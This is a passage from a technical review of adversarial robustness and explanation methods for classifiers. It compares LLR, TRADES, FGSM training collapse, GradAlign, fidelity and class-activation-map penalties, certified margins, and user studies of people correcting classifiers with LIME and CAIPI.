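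The LLR method searches for the input change at which the linear approximation of the loss is least accurate. It then penalises both the approximation error and the rise or fall in loss that the gradient predicts for that change. The search can miss the largest error, so a low measured error doesn't prove robustness.

The comparison covered LLR, adversarial training, TRADES, which balances ordinary accuracy against changes in the output under attack, and CURE, which penalises curvature. The results below are for CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255, on the larger of two networks. All methods used the same architecture and activation function. The strongest attack searches separately for each wrong class.

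| Training | Unaltered images | 20 steps of PGD | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLR | 86.28% | 56.44% | 52.81% |
| TRADES | 88.11% | 53.03% | 50.53% |
| Adversarial training | 85.27% | 57.94% | 49.79% |
| CURE | 84.45% | 49.41% | 45.51% |

Adversarial training ranks first under the weaker attack but third under the strongest. Qin and colleagues correctly point out that LLR loses less accuracy than adversarial training as the attack gets stronger, but TRADES loses even less.

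The LLR result has held up well, with RobustBench listing the network at 52.84% under AutoAttack, almost the same as the original figure. The score is no longer exceptional, though, because the much smaller ResNet-18 with better augmentation, described in the previous section, nearly matches it.

On ImageNet at 4/255, LLR kept 47.0% accuracy under attack, compared with 39.7% for adversarial training. LLR trained in 7 hours instead of 36 on the same hardware, because it needed only two search steps per image instead of 30. This test used 1,000 images and left out the strongest attack, which would have required a search for each of 1,000 classes. At 16/255 the accuracy advantage disappeared (6.1% against 6.3%), and LLR's ordinary accuracy was much lower. The shorter training time is specific to ImageNet at 4/255, since the CIFAR-10 networks used 10 or 15 search steps.

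Without its gradient term, LLR penalizes only the gap. Removing that term lowered accuracy under the strongest attack only from 51.13% to 49.38% on the smaller CIFAR-10 network, but on ImageNet accuracy fell from 47.0% to 41.3%. Penalizing the gap is useful on its own, but controlling the gradient as well clearly helps on harder data.

### When one-step training collapses

Local linearity also determines whether FGSM is useful for training. FGSM finds the most damaging change if the gradient is the same everywhere within the perturbation budget. If the gradient varies, FGSM can produce examples that aren't adversarial, and the network then trains on those.

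Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tracked this on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 at a budget of 8/255. They measured gradient alignment, the average cosine similarity between the gradient at an image and at a random point within the budget. It is 1 if the loss is linear there. Around the 23rd pass through the training data, the network changed abruptly:

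| | Before the collapse | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under FGSM | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| Accuracy under PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Anyone monitoring only FGSM accuracy would have seen a dramatic improvement. The LIME-guided network's results on foggy images had a similar pattern.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced the collapse in a network with only one layer and four filters. One filter had become an edge detector that amplified small noise, switching many of the network's units on or off. Setting that filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71, so it was responsible for most of the lost linearity. They couldn't find a comparable filter in deep networks.

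*Fast is better than free* argues that its random starting points prevent the collapse by making the training examples more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found a simpler reason. A random start makes the final change shorter on average, and linear approximations are more accurate over shorter distances. Plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 instead of 8/255 achieved 45.35% accuracy under PGD, nearly the same as the 45.60% with random starts. Both runs stopped early, so neither figure depends on avoiding collapse until the end of training. Random starts also fail at larger budgets, with robust accuracy falling to zero again at 10/255.

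Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty of one minus the gradient alignment. It prevented the collapse even at 32/255, but made training about three times slower than plain FGSM. The benefit is mainly at larger perturbation budgets. At 8/255, RobustBench lists their CIFAR-10 network at 43.93% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, less than a point above the network from *Fast is better than free*.

Two later papers support the linearity explanation. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) combines a scaled step size with a penalty on the same kind of gap that Qin and colleagues used. *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (2022) finds that adding noise to the images is enough to prevent the collapse. It attributes this to better local linearity, after ruling out the usual benefit of more varied training data.

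Linearity alone doesn't make a network robust, however. The ResNet-18 had a gradient alignment of 0.85 before any training, when it could not yet classify anything. Linearity lets an attack that needs little compute find the damaging changes, and training on those changes makes the network robust.

### Training a network to be easier to explain

Plumb, Perer and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, trained networks so that local linear surrogates would fit them better. For each training input, they draw nearby points, fit a linear model to the network's outputs there and penalise the average squared error of the fit. The penalty is differentiable, so ordinary training can reduce it.

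The full version of the method usually reduced LIME's fidelity error by at least a quarter, and often by more than half, across seven regression datasets and one on deaths in hospital. The models' predictions were about as accurate as before or better. On the hospital data, the error for one class score fell from 0.182 to 0.051. People using the explanations to move a predicted house price into a target range needed 8.00 steps on average with a network trained this way, compared with 11.45 with an ordinary network.

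Plumb and colleagues did not measure adversarial robustness, and there is little reason to expect their fidelity penalty to improve it. They note that a linear model with large coefficients has almost no fidelity error. Suppose a linear classifier for CIFAR-10 images has 3,072 weights, each 1 or −1, and gives some image a score of 3. A linear surrogate with enough samples fits the classifier exactly, so the penalty is zero. But the margin is only 3/3,072, or about 0.001, which is a quarter of one step on the 256-level colour scale.

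For the same classifier and a budget of 8/255, the gap that Qin and colleagues penalise would be about 89, assuming the two-class loss used above. The two methods sound similar but favour quite different networks. Perfect fidelity would make the surrogate's estimate of the margin accurate, which helps find fragile inputs, but it would not enlarge the margin.

Because the penalty averages over random points, it can also miss a rare damaging direction. It needs at least as many samples as features, since a linear model can fit fewer points exactly, making the penalty zero regardless of the network. For CIFAR-10, that means at least 3,072 samples per image in every training step. Plumb and colleagues offer a version that needs less computation because it varies one randomly chosen feature at a time, but it can't detect non-linearity that appears only when features change together.

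### Keeping explanations the same under attack

Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2020) claim in *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification* that training a network to give consistent explanations is enough to make it robust. They use class activation maps, which divide a class's score among the regions of an image. In their theorem, the values in each map add up to the score.

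Because of that property, if a class's score changes by 2, the values in its map must change by at least 2 in total. To make the network classify a cat as a dog, an attack must eliminate the cat score's lead over the dog score, so the changes in the two maps must add up to at least that lead. If the lead is 4, the average change per map must be at least 2. If no attack within the budget can change the maps that much, the network cannot make this mistake.

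Boopathy and colleagues trained networks to keep these changes in the maps small. Their Int method searches for the altered image that changes the maps most. Int2 instead uses an attack aimed at causing a misclassification, then compares the maps. They tested the networks on CIFAR-10 against 200-step PGD attacks.

| Training | Unaltered images | 8/255 | 10/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.5% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
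| Adversarial training | 72.0% | 17.0% | 8.5% |
| Int | 73.5% | 27.0% | 21.0% |
| Int2 | 69.0% | 29.0% | 22.0% |
| Int2 with adversarial training | 68.0% | 33.5% | 28.5% |

With only 200 test images, each robust accuracy has a standard error of roughly three points. The lead over adversarial training is probably too large to be luck, but the comparison is weak because adversarial training reached only 17% here. Qin and colleagues measured 44.54% for the published network from Mądry and colleagues at the same budget, under a strong attack. The ordinary network was also nearly 20 points less accurate than the one Noack and colleagues trained. Consistent maps may have helped these networks, but they did not outperform well-executed adversarial training.

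On MNIST, adversarial training scored 89.0% and Int2 scored 84.5% at an attack budget of 0.3, the budget used for training. At 0.4, adversarial training fell to zero, while Int2 kept 38.5%. Int2 therefore has an advantage if attackers exceed the expected budget, though a tester could also have trained both networks for 0.4.

The claim that explanations alone are enough also needs qualifying. Int and Int2 drop the classification loss on attacked images, but they still search for damaging changes in every training step. The theorem holds whether or not the maps explain anything. A map with a single cell containing the class score would satisfy it, and the method would then only penalise changes in the score under attack. Comparing the real maps with this one-cell version would show what the explanation contributes.

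EGAT uses a penalty similar to the one used by Boopathy and colleagues, but its ablation did not test that penalty. Boopathy and colleagues' results suggest that it could help, though their CIFAR-10 baseline is too weak to show by how much.

### Copying another network's explanations

Noack and colleagues asked whether a network becomes robust if its gradients look meaningful to people. They made saliency maps from one network using SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of an image. They then trained another network so that its gradients were small and pointed in the same direction as the maps. They also tried maps with the pixels randomly shuffled, which removes the pattern but keeps the values.

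| Source of the target maps | Unaltered CIFAR-10 images | 40 steps of PGD at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 84.39% | 1.84% |
| Robust network, pixels shuffled | 85.70% | 1.87% |
| Robust network | 85.69% | 14.25% |

This is close to the control that the LIME-guided experiments lacked. Maps from an ordinary network were no more useful than scrambled ones. An explanation of an ordinary network may accurately describe what the network relies on, but copying it transfers the same fragile features. This result adds to the doubts about the reference network in the LIME-guided method, although that method uses explanations to select features rather than copying gradients.

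Maps from the robust network helped, and their pattern was essential. Small gradients can't fully explain the improvement, because the gradient penalty produced even smaller ones but left less accuracy under attack. In a similar experiment on MNIST, shuffling more of the pixels reduced both robustness and gradient size, so a score based only on the size of LIME's weights would have ranked those networks by robustness in the wrong order.

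However, the robust network had learned its gradients from adversarial training, so the second network was partly copying the result of that training. Even with stronger settings, the second network reached only 18.78%, less than half the 38.4% of the network that supplied its maps. Noack and colleagues say the method is not meant as a practical defence, because it requires an adversarially trained network.

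They found that SmoothGrad maps worked better than the robust network's plain gradients (14.25% against 8.2%), and took this as a sign that interpretability itself matters. But averaging gradients over noisy copies of the input also describes the slope across a neighbourhood instead of at a single point, which could explain the improvement even if it doesn't matter whether people find the maps readable.

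### Exact linear pieces and certified margins

For many networks, the local linear model needs no fitting or approximation. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so a ReLU network is exactly linear within each region of inputs that activate the same units. A score's gradient at any point in the region gives the correct weights for the whole region.

This yields a certified margin in three steps:

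1. For each unit, divide the absolute value of its input by the dual norm of that input's gradient. The smallest result is the distance to the nearest switch.
2. For each rival class, divide the predicted class's lead by the dual norm of the lead's gradient. The smallest result is the linear margin.
3. Take the smaller of the two distances. No shorter change can alter the prediction.

If the linear margin is smaller than the distance to the nearest switch, it equals the true margin. Otherwise, the true margin is at least the distance to that switch and could be much larger.

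Suppose the lender adds one ReLU unit that penalises debt (x₂) above 1.2:

g(x) = 2x₁ − x₂ + 2x₃ − 2 − 4·max(0, x₂ − 1.2).

The applicant at (2, 1, 1) has a debt of 1, so the unit is off and the score is still 3. The local weights are the same as before and imply a margin of 0.6. But the unit switches on once debt rises by 0.2, so the certificate extends only that far. The true margin solves 3 − 5ε − 4(ε − 0.2) = 0, which gives about 0.42. The surrogate has no error near the input, yet it overstates the true margin by about 40%, while the certificate understates it by about half.

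In a large network, some unit is nearly always close to switching. If 10,000 units had switching distances spread evenly between 0 and 1, the nearest would typically be about 0.0001 away, far below the usual perturbation budget of 0.031. A certificate from a single piece would not cover FGSM examples, since they lie on different pieces from the original images.

The nearest switch may also have little effect on the score. If the lender's extra penalty were 0.001 per unit of debt instead of 4, the certificate would still stop at 0.2, even though the true margin would be almost 0.6. A better certificate lets units switch and bounds how much they can change the score. For the lender, the new unit can subtract at most 4(ε − 0.2) at budgets above 0.2, which recovers the exact margin of 0.42. Such a bound is a proven limit on the departure from linearity, which the search in LLR can't provide.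 In deep networks, these bounds usually become looser from layer to layer, because the bounds for each layer include the uncertainty from the one before.

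## Studies of people repairing classifiers with explanations

In the training experiments so far, a program decided which features a classifier should stop using. A person may have knowledge the program lacks, such as that snow in the background doesn't determine whether an animal is a husky or a wolf. Using LIME, people have found and removed some shortcuts, which are cues that predict the label in the training data but not elsewhere. People do much worse at this when they don't know what to look for. The repairs below improved accuracy on new kinds of data, but the researchers did not test whether the repaired classifiers were harder to attack.

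### Snow behind the wolves

Ribeiro and colleagues trained a bad classifier to see whether people would notice. They chose 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, then fitted a logistic regression to features from a pre-trained image network. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise.

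The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They looked at ten predictions, two of which were wrong (a husky in snow and a wolf without snow). They then said whether they trusted the classifier, why, and how they thought it distinguished huskies from wolves. After seeing the same photographs with LIME's explanations, they answered again. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had mentioned snow or the background.

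| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Everyone saw the explanations on the second viewing, so the experiment can't show how much a second look would have helped without them. It also didn't include a sound classifier for comparison, and explanations might have lowered trust in that too. Still, LIME probably accounts for most of the increase from 12 to 25 students who identified the cue. But the conditions were favourable, because the cue was a large white area, two of the ten examples revealed it, and nearly half the students had already thought of it.

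### Deleting words from a newsgroup classifier

The other experiment included a repair of the earlier classifier, which relied on message headers to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. To test it further, Ribeiro and colleagues collected 819 web pages on each subject. The classifier was 94.0% accurate on held-out posts but only 57.3% accurate on the web pages, where guessing would give 50%. The held-out posts had the same kinds of headers as the training posts, so testing on them could not reveal the problem. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes this as a general weakness of ordinary test accuracy, since validation and test data often contain the same shortcuts as the training data.

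Ribeiro and colleagues recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. The workers were not machine-learning experts and did not know that the web pages existed. In the first round, ten workers each read ten posts in which LIME had highlighted ten words, and marked the words that the classifier should not use. The researchers retrained the classifier without the words each worker had marked, which gave ten classifiers. Five new people then worked on each of these, and another five on each of the resulting 50, so the third round produced 250 classifiers. A round took 3.6 minutes on average.

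Accuracy on the web pages improved, although Ribeiro and colleagues show the gain in a graph without stating the final figure. For comparison, a version with many of the misleading features removed by hand scored 69.0% on the web pages and 88.6% on held-out posts. Workers improved the classifier more when a program selected posts whose explanations covered many important words with little repetition than when it selected posts at random.

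With the better selection, workers deleted an average of 200 words over the three rounds. LIME showed each worker at most 100 words per round, so on average they deleted at least two-thirds of the words they saw. Nearly all of those words may have been irrelevant, or workers may have deleted anything that looked doubtful. The workers largely agreed with each other: 174 of the 200 words were each chosen by at least half of them. A comparison group that deleted the same number of listed words at random would show how much the workers' judgement contributed.

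The classifier became more robust to a natural shift, from newsgroup posts to web pages, but it is unclear whether it also became harder to attack. About 99% of the training posts containing "Posting" were about atheism, so adding that word to a post about Christianity could have pushed the prediction toward atheism. Deleting the word from the classifier's vocabulary prevents this, but the retrained classifier may rely more heavily on the remaining words, which an attacker can also add.

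### Turning corrections into training examples

Unwanted features can be deleted from a list of words, but "the background" can't be deleted from an image classifier's inputs in the same way. In *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*, Teso and Kersting (2019) proposed turning a person's correction into new training data instead. Their method, CAIPI, builds on active learning, in which a program selects the unlabelled examples likely to improve it most, and a person labels them.

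CAIPI shows a person its prediction for each example and a LIME explanation of that prediction. If the prediction is wrong, the person supplies the correct label. If the prediction is right but the explanation includes an irrelevant component, the person marks that component. CAIPI then makes several copies of the example, changes only the marked component in each, keeps the label and retrains.

Suppose a lender's records contain only income (x₁) and the branch that handled the application (x₂), each coded as 1 or −1. The training data are one approval at (1, 1) and one refusal at (−1, −1), so the branch predicts the decision as well as income does. A linear support vector machine, which chooses the boundary with the widest Euclidean margin, learns the score 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂.

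A loan officer agrees with the approval but marks "branch" as irrelevant. CAIPI copies the application, switches the branch and keeps the label, which adds an approval at (1, −1). The widest-margin classifier for the three records has the score x₁, so one added record has removed the branch from the decision.

| | Before the correction | After |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ | x₁ |
| Score for an applicant at (1, −1) | 0 | 1 |
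| Euclidean margin at (1, 1) | 1.41 | 1 |
| Margin at (1, 1) when both features can move equally | 1 | 1 |

The repaired classifier handles applicants whose branch no longer matches their income, whereas the original put them exactly on the boundary. But the applicant at (1, 1) is no farther from a refusal than before, and is closer by Euclidean distance. An attacker who had to change both features now needs to change only income. Removing a shortcut can therefore make a classifier more reliable on shifted data without widening its existing margins.

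Teso and Kersting tested the correction step on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small images of clothing in ten classes. They added a 4 × 4 patch to a random corner of each image. The shade of the patch depended on the class in the training images but was random in the test images. Without corrections, a neural network scored 97.8% on the training data and 48.2% on the test data. Adding one corrected copy of each training image raised test accuracy to 82.1%, and adding five raised it to 85.8%. Penalising the network's gradient at the patch, which needs no extra images, gave 85.3%.

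However, *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, the 2018 version of Teso and Kersting's paper, explains that simulated users supplied the corrections, so no person had to find the patch. These corrections were always correct and complete. The result shows that corrections help if someone makes them, but not how often real people would.

The same version reports that the effect depends on the classifier. In a task with small coloured images, two rules fitted all the labels, and the corrections were meant to steer training towards one. The corrections had little effect on a support vector machine that penalised squared weights, but clearly changed one that penalised absolute weights, a penalty that favours rules with few features. *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (2020) applies the same correction step to deep networks.

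The study's 17 human participants, all undergraduates, watched a simulated program learn a rule about tiny black-and-white images and said whether they believed it had learned the right one. They made no corrections themselves. Without explanations, 35% believed the program had learned the right rule. With explanations that came to match the rule, 65% believed it had, and with explanations that never matched, 12% did. The predictions were identical in all three sessions, so the explanations changed what people believed.

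### Predicting what an altered input will do

To spot a fragile prediction, a person needs some idea of how the classifier would respond if the input changed. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, measured how well people could predict a classifier's responses, using more than 2,100 responses from 32 trained undergraduates. The classifiers were neural networks that labelled film reviews as positive or negative, or predicted from a table of personal data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

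In one of Hase and Bansal's two tests, participants studied 16 examples and then predicted the classifier's output on new inputs. In the other, they saw an input and its prediction, then predicted the classifier's output for an altered version. They did each test first without explanations and then with them. Half of the altered inputs kept their original prediction. Hase and Bansal also included equal numbers of correct and incorrect predictions, so participants could not do well just by giving the true label.

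The study compared five kinds of explanation, including LIME and a method based on the decision boundary. The boundary method searches around the input for a version that gets a different prediction with as few edits as possible, then shows those edits one at a time. The table gives the change in participants' accuracy in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| | LIME | Decision-boundary method |
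|---|---|---|
| Text, both tests | +1.0 ± 9.6 | −1.9 ± 13.3 |
| Tabular data, both tests | +11.3 ± 8.8 | +5.3 ± 10.1 |
| New inputs, both kinds of data | +5.7 ± 9.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 |
| Altered inputs, both kinds of data | +5.3 ± 10.6 | +2.5 ± 11.6 |

LIME's gain on tabular data is the only clear improvement in the table. This result needs some caution because Hase and Bansal made 20 such comparisons across the five methods, and about one in 20 would look significant by chance. For altered inputs, the intervals include both a useful benefit and some harm. Only one method clearly helped on those inputs, by 9.5 points. It compares each input with stored examples, but it is itself a classifier and can't explain an existing one.

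One film review shows how LIME can mislead. The classifier judged the original review positive, but its prediction became negative when "bittersweet" was replaced with "teary", "rich" with "vibrant", and "human" in "human events" with "devoid". LIME had listed all three original words, but with weights below 0.04, while the surrogate's constant was 0.91. The surrogate therefore predicted that the score would stay above 0.8 if all three were removed. LIME only tests the effect of removing words, so its weights could not reflect the effect of adding "devoid". Across all the explanation methods, only 7 of 13 answers to this item were correct.

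Participants' opinions were a poor guide to whether an explanation helped. On text, LIME had the highest average rating, 4.78 out of 7, but no detectable effect on accuracy. Higher ratings also did not reliably go with correct predictions about altered inputs. Asking people only whether they find an explanation useful therefore can't establish that they could use it to find a weakness.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

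In the husky experiment, many participants already suspected that the classifier relied on snow. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) examined what happens when users have no such suspicion. They trained image classifiers on data in which a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background appeared in only one class. To confirm that a classifier relied on the cue, they added it to images from other classes and checked that the prediction switched to the linked class more than 85% of the time.

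About 200 people then rated dog-breed classifiers from 1 (definitely would not recommend) to 5 (definitely would). Half had trained a machine-learning model before. Only some knew that the classifier might rely on a spurious cue. Participants saw either predictions alone or one of three kinds of explanation: SmoothGrad maps, the most influential training images, or TCAV scores, which measure how sensitive a class is to a concept that the user defines with example images. The study did not include LIME. The table gives median ratings.

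| Shown with the predictions | Sound classifier, no warning | Sound, warned | Faulty classifier, no warning | Faulty, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only participants who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the faulty classifier. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations was effective without a warning. That slightly understates the effect of SmoothGrad and TCAV, since unwarned participants who saw them rated the faulty classifier a point below the sound one. But their median rating for the faulty classifier was 3, the middle of the scale, which would not stop many people from deploying it. The influential training images lowered the ratings of sound and faulty classifiers equally, so they made people more cautious without helping them tell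 the two apart.

Explanations can also raise false alarms by highlighting a cue that the classifier ignores. Adebayo and colleagues compared explanation maps with an ideal map that highlighted only the cue, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical images. For the hospital tag on hand X-rays, four attribution methods scored 0.65 to 0.81 when the classifier relied on the tag and 0.46 to 0.61 when it ignored the tag, so a highlighted tag was weak evidence that the classifier depended on it. On the dog photographs, plain gradient maps scored higher for the classifier that ignored the cue (0.76) than for the one that used it (0.71). *Feature salience* (2026) argues that what LIME and several other methods highlight depends on how salient a feature is, not on how informative it is for the task.

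An explanation can also miss a shortcut when the cue isn't in the image being explained. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a network that learned to recognise sheep by an artificial patch, and so often classified sheep without the patch as cows. A Grad-CAM map of one of these mistakes could not show the patch because the image didn't contain it, and LIME has the same limitation. Searching for the training images that most influenced the mistake did reveal the patch, because those images showed sheep with it.

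*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), a reply to Adebayo and colleagues, argues that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts after all. It examines whether explanations differ between a classifier with a shortcut and one without it. The X-ray results are compatible with this argument: on images without the tag, three of the four attribution methods gave quite different maps for the faulty and sound classifiers (similarity 0.35 to 0.39). But someone who receives a single classifier usually has no sound version to compare it with.

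A program can instead test many candidate cues, so that nobody has to notice the right one. *UNMASK* (2026) does this for text classifiers. For each cue, it selects the training examples that contain the cue but don't belong to the class the cue suggests. If the classifier predicts that class more often for these examples than for examples without the cue, *UNMASK* tests the cue further with altered texts.

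This screening needs examples that contradict the cue, and the strongest shortcuts have the fewest such examples. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the newsgroup training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. In 1,000 training posts, only about two would contain the word and be about Christianity, which is too few for a reliable comparison.

### Why imperceptible weaknesses are different

A person can correct a classifier's reliance on a shortcut if the explanation shows the shortcut, they recognise it as irrelevant, and they have a way to mark it. Snow in the background of wolf photos meets all three conditions. The blurred background in the experiments by Adebayo and colleagues was much harder to correct for, because the attribution methods could not reliably reveal it even when the researchers knew it was there.

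A small adversarial change meets none of these conditions. Suppose a network correctly labels a photograph "dog", and LIME highlights the dog's head. Under CAIPI's rules, the prediction and explanation are both right, so the person has nothing to correct. A tiny shift in the colour values may still change the network's label, but marking the head as irrelevant would teach the network to ignore good evidence along with any texture that such a shift can disrupt.

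*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports a similar limit in studies with people. Attribution maps show which regions of an image a network relies on, but not what it uses in those regions. When the important regions for two classes looked alike to people, the maps did not help them understand the network, however faithful or simple the maps were.

Showing the person an adversarial example doesn't solve the problem. The person would see a dog labelled "cat" and correct the label, but the program already has the right label, because the change was too small to turn a dog into a cat. Adversarial training adds such examples automatically. Neither the person nor the explanation helps find the damaging change, which is the useful work.

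Marking a visible region also gives limited protection inside it. CAIPI replaces the marked part with random or alternative values, which teaches the classifier to ignore typical variation there. Like training on random noise, this probably does little against the worst variation an attacker could choose. In the Fashion-MNIST experiment, the patch covers 16 of an image's 784 pixels, so an attacker could still change the other 768 even if the network ignored the patch completely. Teso and Kersting suggest creating only "adversarial" corrected copies, meaning those that influence the current classifier, but leave this for future work.

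People may be more useful for repairing classifiers when attackers can only make changes that a person can understand. If adding one word reverses a text classifier's decision, or applying at a different branch reverses a lender's, a person can judge whether it should. Correcting the classifier might then make it harder to attack as well as more reliable on new data. To test this, researchers would need to run the same adaptive attack before and after the repair, and compare human corrections with the same number of random ones.

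The experiments above did not measure whether the repaired classifiers were harder to fool. Ribeiro and colleagues reported accuracy on web pages, while Teso and Kersting reported accuracy with a randomised patch, the quality of explanations and people's trust. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) compared giving no feedback, correcting decisions and correcting explanations in a text-classification task. It examined how much users trust the system, how accurate they think it is and how relevant they find its explanations. People may trust a classifier more after correcting it, but that doesn't show that it has become more robust.
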